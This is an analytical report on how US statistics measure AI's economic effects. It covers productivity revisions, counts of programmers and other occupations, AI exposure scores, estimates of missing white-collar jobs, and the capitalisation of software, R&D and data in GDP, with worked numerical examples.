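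The job revision accounts for a small part of the estimated 2.7% productivity growth. Removing 403,000 of about 159 million payroll jobs lowers employment at the end of 2025 by about 0.25%. If hours fell in proportion, productivity growth during the year would be about 0.25 percentage points higher. The rest depends on output and on hiring that was already slow before the revision.

BLS spread the larger benchmark revision, of 898,000 jobs, over the 12 months to March 2025. This lowered estimated job growth in 2024 by about 670,000, or three-quarters of the revision, which is one reason BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth for that year from 2.8% to 3.0%.

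### Did productivity speed up in 2025?

According to the March release, average productivity was 2.2% higher in 2025 than in 2024, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.4%. The release also put growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, which is close to Brynjolfsson's 2.7%.

The two methods give opposite directions for the change. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calculated from the same data that productivity had grown by 2.8% over one year and by 2.5% a year over two, which implies growth of about 2.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2024.

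| Productivity growth, as of March 2026 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual average | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Fourth quarter to fourth quarter | about 2.2% | 2.8% |

Productivity growth therefore slowed in 2025 by one measure and sped up by the other. The comparison between fourth quarters is better for dating a turning point, because annual averages partly reflect growth from the previous year. But the fourth-quarter comparison depends heavily on the estimate for a single quarter, and BEA kept revising that estimate down.

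### The shrinking fourth quarter

The 3.7% growth rate that Brynjolfsson used was a running forecast, because BEA had not yet published a fourth-quarter figure. BEA (2026) first estimated growth at 1.4% and cut this to 0.7% in March. Its third estimate was 0.5% (BEA, 2026). By November the estimate was 0.2%, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

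These are annual rates, so growth of 3.7% means GDP rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, while 0.2% means it rose by 0.05%. If the forecast and the November figure are applied to the same starting level, GDP at the end of 2025 was nearly 0.9% lower than the forecast implied. This shortfall is more than three times the effect of the 403,000 missing jobs, and it moves productivity in the opposite direction.

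The comparison overstates the damage to Brynjolfsson's argument, because the shutdown explains much of the weak quarter. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March*, reports that federal spending and investment fell at an annual rate of 16.6%. But headline productivity excludes government, and BLS still estimated growth in the output it covers at 2.6% when estimated GDP growth was 1.4%. The first disappointing GDP figure therefore did little to undermine his estimate for the year, although later downward revisions weakened it.

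BLS corrected hours in early 2026, but BEA did not revise its output figures for the same years until September, when its annual update covered the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. For about seven months, published productivity figures combined corrected hours with uncorrected output. Claims of a productivity boom that rest on a benchmark revision are safer once both hours and output have been revised.

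### Hoarded workers

As in Britain, even a correct productivity figure doesn't show what caused the growth. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the most detailed reply to the AI explanation. It attributes the faster growth since 2022 mainly to firms that kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their workforces shrink relative to output. Productivity rises during this adjustment and then levels off, without any new technology.

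Three pieces of evidence support this view. First, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013-19, while output growth barely changed. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%. Second, the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, and none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would do so. Third, a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, when labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

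The industry comparison is the strongest of the three for earlier years, but its productivity data end in 2024, so it can't rule out a gain from AI in 2025, the year in dispute. The San Francisco measure also removes the contribution of additional equipment. If a firm's staff produce more because it bought them better computers, its labour productivity rises but this measure doesn't. The near-zero result therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the growth in labour productivity was a temporary effect of the business cycle.

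Slow hiring has other possible causes. The new population controls reflect lower immigration, and when fewer immigrants arrive, the economy adds fewer jobs even if technology stays the same. Wiseman links the weak job growth of 2025 to uncertainty over trade and immigration policy. The Decoder says that GDP growth may reflect spending on AI infrastructure, which counts as output whether or not AI raises productivity.

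Some economists found the revised data more persuasive. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains seen in controlled studies were not yet visible in national figures. In March 2026 he changed his assessment and reported that Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson. He also summarised a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, whose answers implied that AI had raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

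Annual productivity growth of 2.2% in 2025 was 0.8 points above Brynjolfsson's ten-year average, so the estimated gains of 0.4% to 0.8% would explain between half and all of the difference. However, these estimates come from executives' reports about their own companies, and the same survey found that executives perceived larger gains than their revenue implied. The survey makes an AI contribution plausible but does not show that the missing payroll jobs were evidence of it.

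### The figures since February

Later data partly support Brynjolfsson. The December issue of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports productivity growth of 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%. This is well above the 2007–2019 average of 1.5%, though a little below his figure of 2.7%.

Growth was very uneven within that year. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.9% in the third. For growth over the whole year to be 2.4%, the two quarters before those must have averaged only about 1.3%:

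four-quarter growth ≈ (1.3 + 1.3 + 2.1 + 4.9) ÷ 4 = 2.4

The slow half-year includes the fourth quarter of 2025, for which BLS first estimated productivity growth of 2.8%. When the claim of a take-off was attracting the most attention, in spring 2026, productivity had recently been growing more slowly than its pre-pandemic average. The rebound came later, and a single quarter accounts for much of it.

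BLS has already revised its estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter substantially. In November, its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%. A month later BLS put it at 2.4%, because it had raised growth in the third quarter itself from 3.6% to 4.9%. Nearly all of that increase came from output growth, which BLS revised up by 1.2 points, while it cut growth in hours by 0.1 points. Brown attributes the stronger GDP figure behind the output revision to consumer spending and business investment, including software and the construction of AI data centres.

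Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month that quarter despite strong growth. Slow hiring could also have raised output per hour, if output held up for some other reason. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked, so the figure is consistent with either explanation.

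Misjudging the cause of the recent productivity improvement would be expensive. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, began assuming that AI would raise future productivity, according to CSIS. CSIS calculates that federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast if the recent improvement turned out to be temporary.

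The next benchmark revision is unlikely to settle the question. If the preliminary figure of 79,000 jobs holds, it will change payroll employment by about 0.05%, too little to alter the productivity trend. Revisions to output could be much larger. On 30 September 2026, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. That changed the level of GDP by about 0.2%, several times the likely effect of the jobs revision.

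## Occupation lists and the counting of programmers

The payroll survey counts American jobs by industry but doesn't record what people do in them. Most claims about AI and employment concern particular kinds of work, such as programming or customer service, so they rely on counts by occupation. These counts depend on a list of occupations and on how statisticians match each worker to an occupation on it.

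### From a job to a code

CPS interviewers ask people for their job title and usual duties, and the Census Bureau uses the answers to assign one of 570 occupation codes. According to the Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations*, clerks choose the code using an index of more than 32,000 job titles, together with the person's industry and type of employer.

The codes are based on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) but are less detailed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) defines a job as the set of activities one person performs, and an occupation as a group of similar jobs. A "coronary care unit staff nurse", for example, belongs to the occupation of registered nurse. Clerks should classify a job by the work performed. If a job fits two occupations, they choose the one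 that needs more skill or, if both need the same level of skill, the one that takes more of the person's time.

A worker's tasks can change a great deal without changing their occupation code. A paralegal who used to draft documents and now checks drafts written by AI stays in the same occupation. Edits to the index can also move workers between occupations when their work hasn't changed. In 2020 the Census Bureau reassigned some job titles from supervisors of personal care workers to personal service managers. The number of supervisors then fell by more than the pandemic could explain, while the number of managers rose. The Bureau also added job titles for data scientists, whom clerks had previously spread across many codes. This enlarged the category that includes them, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the increase for a hiring boom caused by AI.

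### Programmers and developers

The SOC separates computer programmers, who write code, from software developers, who also design the software. In practice the two overlap heavily. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, examined a public sample of job descriptions that people wrote on a 2018 Census Bureau survey. Some people classified as developers had written "write code" or "programming", and some classified as programmers had written "design and implement software". Jobs with the title "software engineer" are classified under developers, so a company that renames its programmers software engineers can reduce the count of programmers without changing anyone's work.

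Reports that programming jobs have collapsed usually concern workers classified as programmers, a smaller group than developers. In 2022, programmers made up 0.288% of employment in the CPS and developers 1.369%. Applied to about 158 million jobs, these shares give 455,000 programmers and 2.16 million developers. The table shows what would happen to the total if a quarter of programming jobs disappeared.

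| | 2022 | Programmers down 25%, developers unchanged | Programmers down 25%, developers up 5.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 455,000 | 341,000 | 341,000 |
| Developers | 2,163,000 | 2,163,000 | 2,277,000 |
| Both | 2,618,000 | 2,504,000 (−4.3%) | 2,618,000 (no change) |

Even if every programming job had disappeared, the combined total of programmers and developers would have fallen by only 17%. The total could collapse only if developers also lost jobs in large numbers, and Crane and Soto found that employment in a broader group of coding occupations kept growing after ChatGPT's release, though much more slowly than before. But if AI replaces routine coding first, a fall in the number of programmers may be an early sign of that replacement, and it would be hard to see in a total made up mostly of developers.

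The household and employer surveys also count these workers differently. In the CPS, workers describe their own jobs, while in BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), employers report how many people they have in each occupation. Crane and Soto think the employer survey is probably more accurate, partly because its sample is larger. But it leaves out the self-employed, and each published figure combines three years of responses, which makes turning points harder to see. The CPS has neither problem, but its estimates for single occupations are noisy.

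Total employment also grew by only 0.3% in the CPS between March 2023 and March 2024, compared with 1.2% in the payroll survey. If programmers had remained a constant share of all workers, their number would have grown by 0.3% or 1.2%, depending on which total an analyst used. Crane and Soto multiply each occupation's share of employment in the CPS by the payroll total. They note that without this adjustment, employment growth in many occupations would wrongly appear to have slowed after the pandemic.

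### Converting one list to another

When an agency adopts a new list of occupations, it can convert the old counts with a crosswalk, a table showing what share of each old occupation belongs in each new one:

count in a new occupation = sum of (count in each old occupation × share of it that moves to the new one)

Suppose a new list replaces programmers and developers with "code writers" and "software designers". In 2024, clerks classify a sample of workers under both lists. They find that 80% of programmers and 30% of developers are code writers. With 400,000 programmers and 2 million developers, the crosswalk gives:

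code writers = (400,000 × 0.80) + (2,000,000 × 0.30) = 920,000

By 2028 the old counts are the same, but AI now writes much of the code, and many workers have moved from writing code to planning and checking it. Only 50% of programmers and 15% of developers are still code writers, so the true number is 500,000. The result of the conversion depends on which year's shares the agency uses:

| Code writers | 2024 | 2028 |
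|---|---|---|
| True number | 920,000 | 500,000 |
| Converted with 2024 shares | 920,000 | 920,000 |
| Converted with 2028 shares | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Using either year's shares would obscure a 46% fall. If the agency used the 2024 shares until it switched lists in 2028, the whole loss of 420,000 would appear at the switch and look like a break in the series. If it measured the shares in 2028 and applied them to earlier years, the loss would never appear. A crosswalk works only while the shares stay constant, and automation changes them by changing what people in an occupation do. Classifying samples from several years under both lists would solve the problem, if the agency had kept the original job descriptions.

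Another solution is to merge categories until each old one fits within a new one, so no shares are needed. Crane and Soto did this for industries. Merging programmers with developers works the same way and loses the same kind of detail.

### Crane and Soto's estimate

To decide which occupations involve coding, Crane and Soto used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations. It rates how important computer programming is to most of them on a scale from 1 to 5, based on surveys of workers and experts' assessments. Crane and Soto set their threshold at 2.76, just high enough to exclude managers of computer systems, who score 2.75. The ten occupations above it made up 3.7% of employment in 2022, or about 5.8 million people.

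O*NET has no programming rating for software developers, so Crane and Soto first estimated one from its list of developers' tasks. That estimate, 2.28, would have excluded more than a third of their coders. The task list covers planning, reports and meetings with clients but barely mentions writing code, and Crane and Soto concluded that it described the job badly. They then trained a model to recognise programming in the job descriptions from the 2018 survey. Developers ranked near the top, so Crane and Soto set the rating to 4. This judgement call seems sound, and leaving developers out doesn't change the overall result.

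Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. Part of this slowdown could have come from problems in the technology industry unrelated to AI. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. For example, if half of all coders worked in an industry whose workforce grew by 4% and half in one whose workforce grew by 2%, coder employment should grow by 3%. Any shortfall must come from something specific to coders.

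On this measure, annual growth in coder employment has been about 3 percentage points lower since ChatGPT. Over roughly three years, that adds up to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of these people would have found work in other occupations, and AI may also be changing what those occupations involve. Someone who would once have become a programmer may now be a manager who writes code with AI, and that work would not appear in the count of coders.

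Crane and Soto's estimate holds up when they omit the pandemic or use smoother population weights, but it is sensitive to the definition of a coder. When they made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also unclear. A statistical test placed the change in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, while the gap between actual and expected employment widened significantly only in mid-2024. Crane and Soto suspect that the test did not separate the end of the pandemic from a later effect of AI. A 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive could also have contributed to the slowdown, though they found a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

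The size of the effect also depends on which survey measures the industries. In the industries that rely most on coders, annual growth in coder employment fell by 6.2 points after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto's industry adjustment, based on the CPS, explains 2.7 points of this and leaves about 3.6. But they also report payroll data for a similar group of industries, where annual employment growth fell from 3.8% before the pandemic to −1.0% after the release. Subtracting this 4.8-point drop instead would leave only about 1.5 points. This rough check overstates the industry effect because the payroll figures include coders, but it still suggests that the slowdown specific to coders could be well below 3 points in these industries.

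### Exposure scores

Many studies select occupations by an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already helps with. A prominent example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at their employers.

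Such results depend on which occupations count as exposed. Crane and Soto compared a score based on GPT-4's ratings of O*NET tasks with one based on people's use of Anthropic's Claude. The most exposed occupations under each score covered about a fifth of employment, but the two groups shared only about half their workers. Both groups included nearly all coders, so the choice of score matters less for programmers than for other office workers.

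In August 2026, BLS combined five scores into a single classification. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that three of the scores are theoretical. One measures how closely AI applications match the abilities an occupation needs, and the other two measure whether a language model could halve the time its tasks take. The remaining two scores reflect actual use of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converted each score into a percentile rank:

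percentile rank = number of occupations with a lower score ÷ number of occupations scored

BLS then took the median rank across the three theoretical scores and the median rank across the two scores based on use. An algorithm used the two medians to sort 831 occupations into four categories, from "low" to "very high". For 75 occupations, BLS had to estimate at least one missing rank.

Percentile ranks put very different scores on a common scale, but they can't show whether exposure is rising overall. In this invented example, AI becomes much more capable between two years:

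| Occupation | Score in 2023 | Score in 2027 | Percentile rank in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Accountant | 0.50 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Programmer | 0.70 | 0.95 | 75% |

The average score rises from 0.36 to 0.60, but every rank stays the same. An occupation can rise in rank only by passing another, so its rank can fall even as AI takes over more of its work. Repeating the original task ratings with newer models would show an overall increase, because those scores measure how much of the work AI could speed up.

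BLS states that its categories are relative and do not predict job losses. They are also partly out of date, because the theoretical scores are based on the AI of mid-2023 or earlier. Most of the five sources leave out image and video generation, so illustrators may rank too low even relative to other occupations.

### Eighteen exposed occupations

In November 2024, BLS published a list of 18 occupations that it reasonably expected AI to affect, including customer service representatives, several kinds of secretary, and credit clerks. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in the group fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, based on new OEWS data from May 2026. Employment in the 17 occupations other than medical secretaries fell by 1.6%, as it had the year before.

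The group had about 10 million jobs, so a fall of 0.2% is about 20,000. A fall of 1.6% in the other 17 occupations would be roughly 130,000 to 160,000, depending on how many of the 10 million were medical secretaries. Medical secretaries must therefore have gained roughly 110,000 to 140,000 jobs. That is large for an occupation that BLS projects will grow by only 4% by 2034, according to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026). Demand for healthcare is an obvious reason, but some employers may also have started reporting their clinics' general secretaries as medical ones.

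The decline in the other 17 depends just as heavily on one occupation. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, which accounts for most or all of the net loss. Combined employment in the remaining 16 fell by at most about half a percent. The data are therefore good evidence of a decline in customer service jobs but much weaker evidence of a general decline in exposed occupations.

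Some of the occupations on the list were also shrinking long before generative AI. Savage reports that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024. A different list can reverse the result. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that jobs grew in the most exposed occupations, and that they grew faster for men than for women.

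### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005-19 trend had continued, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think AI may be discouraging companies from hiring, but they also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

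The November estimate probably counts white-collar jobs by industry, not by kind of work. Irwin and Brown don't define the term, but the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists the "core white-collar sectors" as finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in these sectors peaked in April 2023 and had fallen by 2% by June 2026, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The group in the November estimate also shrank by about 2% after April 2023, losing about 700,000 jobs. The two groups are not identical, however. An earlier estimate by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, implies about 34.5 million jobs in these sectors, 2.6 million more than the November estimate.

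A definition based on industries counts a cleaner at an office-services company as a white-collar worker but excludes an accountant at a hospital. If a carmaker stops using a software contractor and hires the contractor's programmers, measured white-collar employment falls even though the same people are doing the same work. The estimate therefore can't show whether office work is disappearing throughout the economy.

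The number of missing jobs also depends on the years used for the trend:

| Estimate | Years used for the trend | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Levanon, early 2026 | 2015-19 | about 3 million |
| Axios, February 2026 | 2010-19 | 2.3 million |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November 2026 | 2005-19 | 1.5 million |

The second figure comes from Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Differences in group size don't explain the range, because the shortfall also varies as a share of expected jobs, from about 8% in Levanon's estimate to 4.5% in November's. The longest period includes the recession of 2008-09, which probably lowers the trend. Small differences in the trend have a large effect after seven years, since lowering expected growth by 0.1 percentage points a year reduces the shortfall by about 230,000 jobs.

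The choice of years also affects the argument about causes. Levanon argues that these sectors didn't overhire during the pandemic, because employment in late 2022 had only just returned to its 2015-19 trend. If the trend were lower, the same employment would have been above normal, and some of the later decline could be a correction. He adds that the gap is still widening, which is harder to explain as a correction, but a trend that was too steep would also produce a widening gap.

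Revisions to the payroll survey could also shrink the gap. Levanon found 246,000 missing jobs in the information sector, and BLS expects to add 87,000 jobs to its count for that sector in its next benchmark revision, which would account for about a third of them. Hiring in these industries has clearly weakened, since there is a shortfall on all three trends, but the number of jobs AI has prevented is much less certain.

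### The 2028 list

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal statistical standards, plans to finish its review of the SOC by the beginning of 2027. BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final codes and titles for 2027 and their first use by federal agencies for 2028. The committee in charge proposed keeping the 23 major groups, such as computer and mathematical occupations, because users strongly prefer continuity. Totals for these groups should therefore remain fairly comparable over time. Breaks are more likely in the data for detailed occupations, which most studies of AI need.

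The surveys may also switch at different times. The CPS adopted the 2022 industry codes only in 2025, and a similar delay would leave it using the old occupation list until 2031. The employer survey combines three years of responses, so during the changeover BLS would have to convert some of them from the old list to the new one. For a few years, a difference between the two surveys' counts of programmers could come from their use of different lists.

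Keeping the 2018 list would avoid a break in the series, but its categories would become increasingly out of date. Under the current rules, clerks put workers who fit no listed occupation into "all other" categories, so a new job such as supervising teams of AI agents could grow for years without a count of its own. The revision is worth making, but agencies will need crosswalks based on more than one year of data. Someone comparing programmers in 2022 and 2030 will need to know how workers in the old occupations would have been divided among the new ones before ChatGPT, and a sample classified only in 2028 can't show that.

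## Counting software, research, data and AI as investment

The number of programmers also affects GDP. When a company writes software for its own use, there is no sale to record, so BEA estimates the software's value from how many people work on it and what they earn. That value has counted towards GDP only since 1999, when BEA began to treat software as investment. Statisticians call this kind of change capitalisation, and the latest international standard extends it from software and research to data.

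### How capitalisation changes GDP

Suppose a bakery chain sells $1,000 of bread and buys a $100 ordering program from a software company, and neither company buys anything else.

| | Software as an intermediate input | Software as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's sales | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Software subtracted as a cost | −$100 | 0 |
| Bakery's value added | $900 | $1,000 |
| Software company's value added | $100 | $100 |
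| GDP | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The same $100 of spending adds nothing to GDP in the first column and $100 in the second. The result is similar if the bakery's own staff write the program, which statisticians call own-account software. The old treatment counted their wages only as part of the cost of making bread. Under the new one, the bakery has produced $1,000 of bread and $100 of software in the same working hours, so its measured productivity is also higher.

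Capitalising government software has a smaller effect on GDP. BEA values most government output at cost, so a tax office's new program was already in GDP as government consumption. The change moves that spending to investment and adds only the program's depreciation, the value it loses each year.

A higher level of GDP doesn't necessarily mean faster growth. That depends on how quickly spending on the new asset grows:

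new growth rate = old growth rate + s × (growth of the new asset − old growth rate)

Here s is investment in the asset as a share of GDP, with that investment included in GDP. If the share is 2% and the investment grows by 10% while GDP on the old definition grows by 3%, capitalising the asset adds 0.14 percentage points to measured growth. If the investment also grows by 3%, capitalisation doesn't change measured growth, and if the investment stays flat, capitalisation lowers measured growth by 0.06 points. Counting AI spending as investment therefore raises measured growth during an AI spending boom and can lower it afterwards.

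### Software in 1999

In October 1999 BEA began to count packaged, custom and own-account software (software that organizations develop for their own use) as investment. Previously it had counted only software that manufacturers built into their equipment. BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) puts total software investment in 1998 at $159 billion, of which 34% was own-account. Adding a major new feature to an existing system counted as investment, but repairs did not, including work on the Y2K date bug.

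The revision raised estimated GDP for 1998 by 2.9%. Seskin, in *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts*, attributes 2.0 percentage points of that increase to new definitions, chiefly the one for software, and the rest to better data and methods. According to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd quarter 1999 (advance); Revised Estimates, 1959-99* (1999), the revision raised estimated average growth by 0.2 percentage points for 1959-98 and by 0.4 points for 1992-98.

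Software explains less than half of the larger figure. BEA estimated that software contributed 0.15 to 0.20 points a year to growth in 1989-98. In a rough calculation, the St. Louis Fed (1999) put the effect of the reclassification at about 0.1 points during the expansion that began in 1991. Business software was 1.4% of GDP in 1998, and real software investment grew by 13.4% a year from 1992, about ten points faster than GDP on the old definition. The formula multiplies that share by the difference in growth rates, which gives a similar result of 0.14 points.

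Because of the revision, BLS raised its estimate of growth in output per hour outside farming for 1979-98 from 1.1% to 1.6% a year, which lifted the total gain over those 19 years from about 23% to about 35%. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the revision showed that the accounts had left out some of the missing growth. But software probably accounted for less than half of the productivity revision too, since BEA also adopted better price indexes and a new measure of banking services.

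Estimates of a newly counted asset can be unreliable. In 2001 BEA cut its estimate of annual GDP growth between 1997 and 2000 from 4.5% to 4.2%. Lower estimates of growth in software investment accounted for about half of the cut, or roughly 0.15 percentage points, which is about as much as counting software had added to growth.

### Research in 2013

BEA first tested the next change in a satellite account, which is kept separate from headline GDP. *Research and Development Satellite Account Update* (Lee and Schmidt, 2010) used this account to show how GDP since 1959 would change if research and development (R&D) counted as investment. BEA adopted the new treatment in July 2013 and extended it to films, books, music and other artistic originals. BEA (2013) justified this by arguing that such works last for years, have identifiable owners and contribute repeatedly to production, as machines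 do.

The Joint Economic Committee's *Improving the Measurement of Gross Domestic Product* projected that counting R&D as investment would raise real GDP by a little over 2% and that counting creative works would add another 0.5%. The whole revision raised GDP for 2012 by $560 billion, or 3.6%, according to CaixaBank Research's *United States* (2013), but that figure includes the effects of new data and other changes in method.

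Counting R&D as investment had a small effect on measured growth. Bloomberg's *The Rise of the Intangible Economy* (2013) quotes a BEA estimate that it raised average growth for 1959-2007 from 3.32% to 3.39%. If R&D was about 2% of GDP throughout, the formula implies that it grew roughly 3.5 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the economy, a much smaller gap than software's in the 1990s.

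BEA applied the new treatment to the whole series back to 1929, so the published figures have no break in 2013 like the CPS break in 1994. Mixing figures published before and after the change can still mislead. Comparing GDP for 2011 from an old report with GDP for 2012 from a new one would wrongly suggest a boom. Ratios to GDP also changed. SSTI notes that a country's R&D spending as a share of GDP, a common measure of innovation, fell slightly because measured GDP had increased.

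### Data and AI in the 2025 standard

The 2013 change followed the 2008 version of the SNA, the international standard for national accounts. The 2025 version also counts data that organisations produce for their own use as investment. This removes an inconsistency in the treatment of identical databases, which counted as assets if a firm built them to sell but not if it built them for its own use.

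Data counts as an asset only if it is digital and useful in production for more than a year. Recording and organising data counts as producing the asset, but analysing it does not. By-products of ordinary business count only if a firm deliberately stores or organises them for another purpose. A supermarket's till records, for example, can become an asset if the supermarket organises them to plan its deliveries. Data gathered for research is already counted as R&D, so some of the data that AI developers collect may never appear in the new data category.

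*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) explains that the new standard also makes AI a distinct type of software. This adds nothing to GDP by itself, because software already counts as investment. It should show how much of that investment goes into AI, but it will miss much of the AI that firms rent. Suppose one insurer spends $10 million building a model to assess claims, and another pays $10 million for a year's access to an AI developer's model. Statisticians count the first insurer's spending as investment, but they treat the second's as an intermediate input and subtract it from that insurer's output, so it adds nothing to GDP beyond what the insurer sells. GDP would therefore rise if firms switched from renting AI to building it, even if they did the same work with it.

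Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect data on the AI services that firms buy, which current surveys usually combine with other software services. Britain and the EU also combine software R&D with copies of finished software, which makes it harder to tell a firm developing AI from one installing it.

Countries will adopt the standard at different times, and some have not yet adopted even the 2008 standard. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, set a target window of 2029-30 and expect EU countries to start publishing on the new basis in 2029. *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, 2026) still gave that window in January 2026. The strategy calls for countries to recalculate earlier years, which should prevent breaks within each country's series, but comparisons between countries will mix the old and new definitions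 for a while, as they did after the 2013 change to the definition of employment.

### What data would add to American GDP

BEA has already estimated the effect for the United States. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, values data by the sum of costs, because firms don't sell the data they keep for themselves:

investment in data = cost factor × sum over occupations of (workers × average pay × share of time spent producing data)

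BEA estimates the share of time mainly from online job advertisements that mention relevant skills. The share is 90% for data entry clerks, 60% for database administrators, 40% for data scientists and 10% for software developers. BEA then lowers some shares to avoid double-counting work already included in R&D or software. If the initial share for an occupation is 40% and a fifth of its workers mainly do research, the share falls to 32%.

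The cost factor allows for equipment, purchased services and other non-labour costs. It is the ratio of output to labour costs in data processing and computer programming, averaged over ten years. With a factor of 2, ten database administrators who each earn $100,000 would produce data worth $1.2 million a year (10 × $100,000 × 0.60 × 2).

On this basis, investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, when it was about 3% of GDP. Counting it would raise average annual GDP growth for 2002-24 by 0.07 percentage points, from 2.14% to 2.21%. The formula for capitalisation gives the same result, since real investment in data grew by about 4.5% a year and 3% of the gap between that and GDP growth is 0.07 points.

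| Asset | Approximate effect on the level of GDP | Effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, adopted in 1999 | up to 2.0% in 1998 | 0.1 to 0.2 points in the 1990s |
| R&D, adopted in 2013 | a little over 2% | 0.07 points, 1959-2007 |
| Data, experimental | nearly 3% in 2024 | 0.07 points, 2002-24 |

It is much more certain that the effect on growth is small than that the estimated level is right. Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022) estimated investment in data at $186 billion in 2021, less than the new figure for 1997. Their estimate covered only businesses, but it included some data analysis that the new one leaves out. Differences in scope and methods have therefore changed the estimated size of the asset several-fold.

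Data also loses value quickly. BEA assumes that a third of the remaining value disappears each year, which put depreciation at 2.54% of GDP in 2024. Most of that year's investment therefore replaced data that was becoming obsolete. GDP doesn't subtract depreciation, so counting data as investment would raise GDP by far more than the country's stock of useful data grows.

Capitalising data has opposite effects on two measures of productivity. Labour productivity rises because measured output grows faster while hours stay the same. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and other inputs doesn't explain, falls slightly because data becomes a capital input as well as an output. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, found these effects for 2002-24:

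| Contribution to annual GDP growth, in points | Without data | With data |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.964 | 1.076 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| TFP | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Total | 2.203 | 2.275 |

Some growth that had looked like greater efficiency came from using more data. Counting data as investment lowered measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth most in industries such as oil extraction and computer systems design, but raised it in education and legal services, where the newly counted output grew faster than the newly counted inputs.

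### When AI does the programming

When software is valued by sum of costs, measured investment can fall even as output rises if AI replaces people whose pay is counted in those costs. Suppose a company has 100 programmers who each earn $100,000 and spend half their time on new software. AI then allows 40 of them to write 50% more code than all 100 did before.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
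| Programmers | 100 | 40 |
| Labour cost of new software | $5 million | $2 million |
| Measured investment, with a cost factor of 2 | $10 million | $4 million |
| Amount of useful code | 100 | 150 |

Measured investment falls by 60% while the amount of code rises by half. The lower dollar figure could be correct, since cheaper code may well be worth less per line. The error comes from converting dollars into volume. The deflator would have to fall by about 73% to show a 50% increase. But when BEA introduced its method for own-account software, it based prices on wages and other costs, and assumed no economies of scale and little scope for learning. If wages stayed the same, so would the deflator, and the volume of software would appear to fall by 60%.

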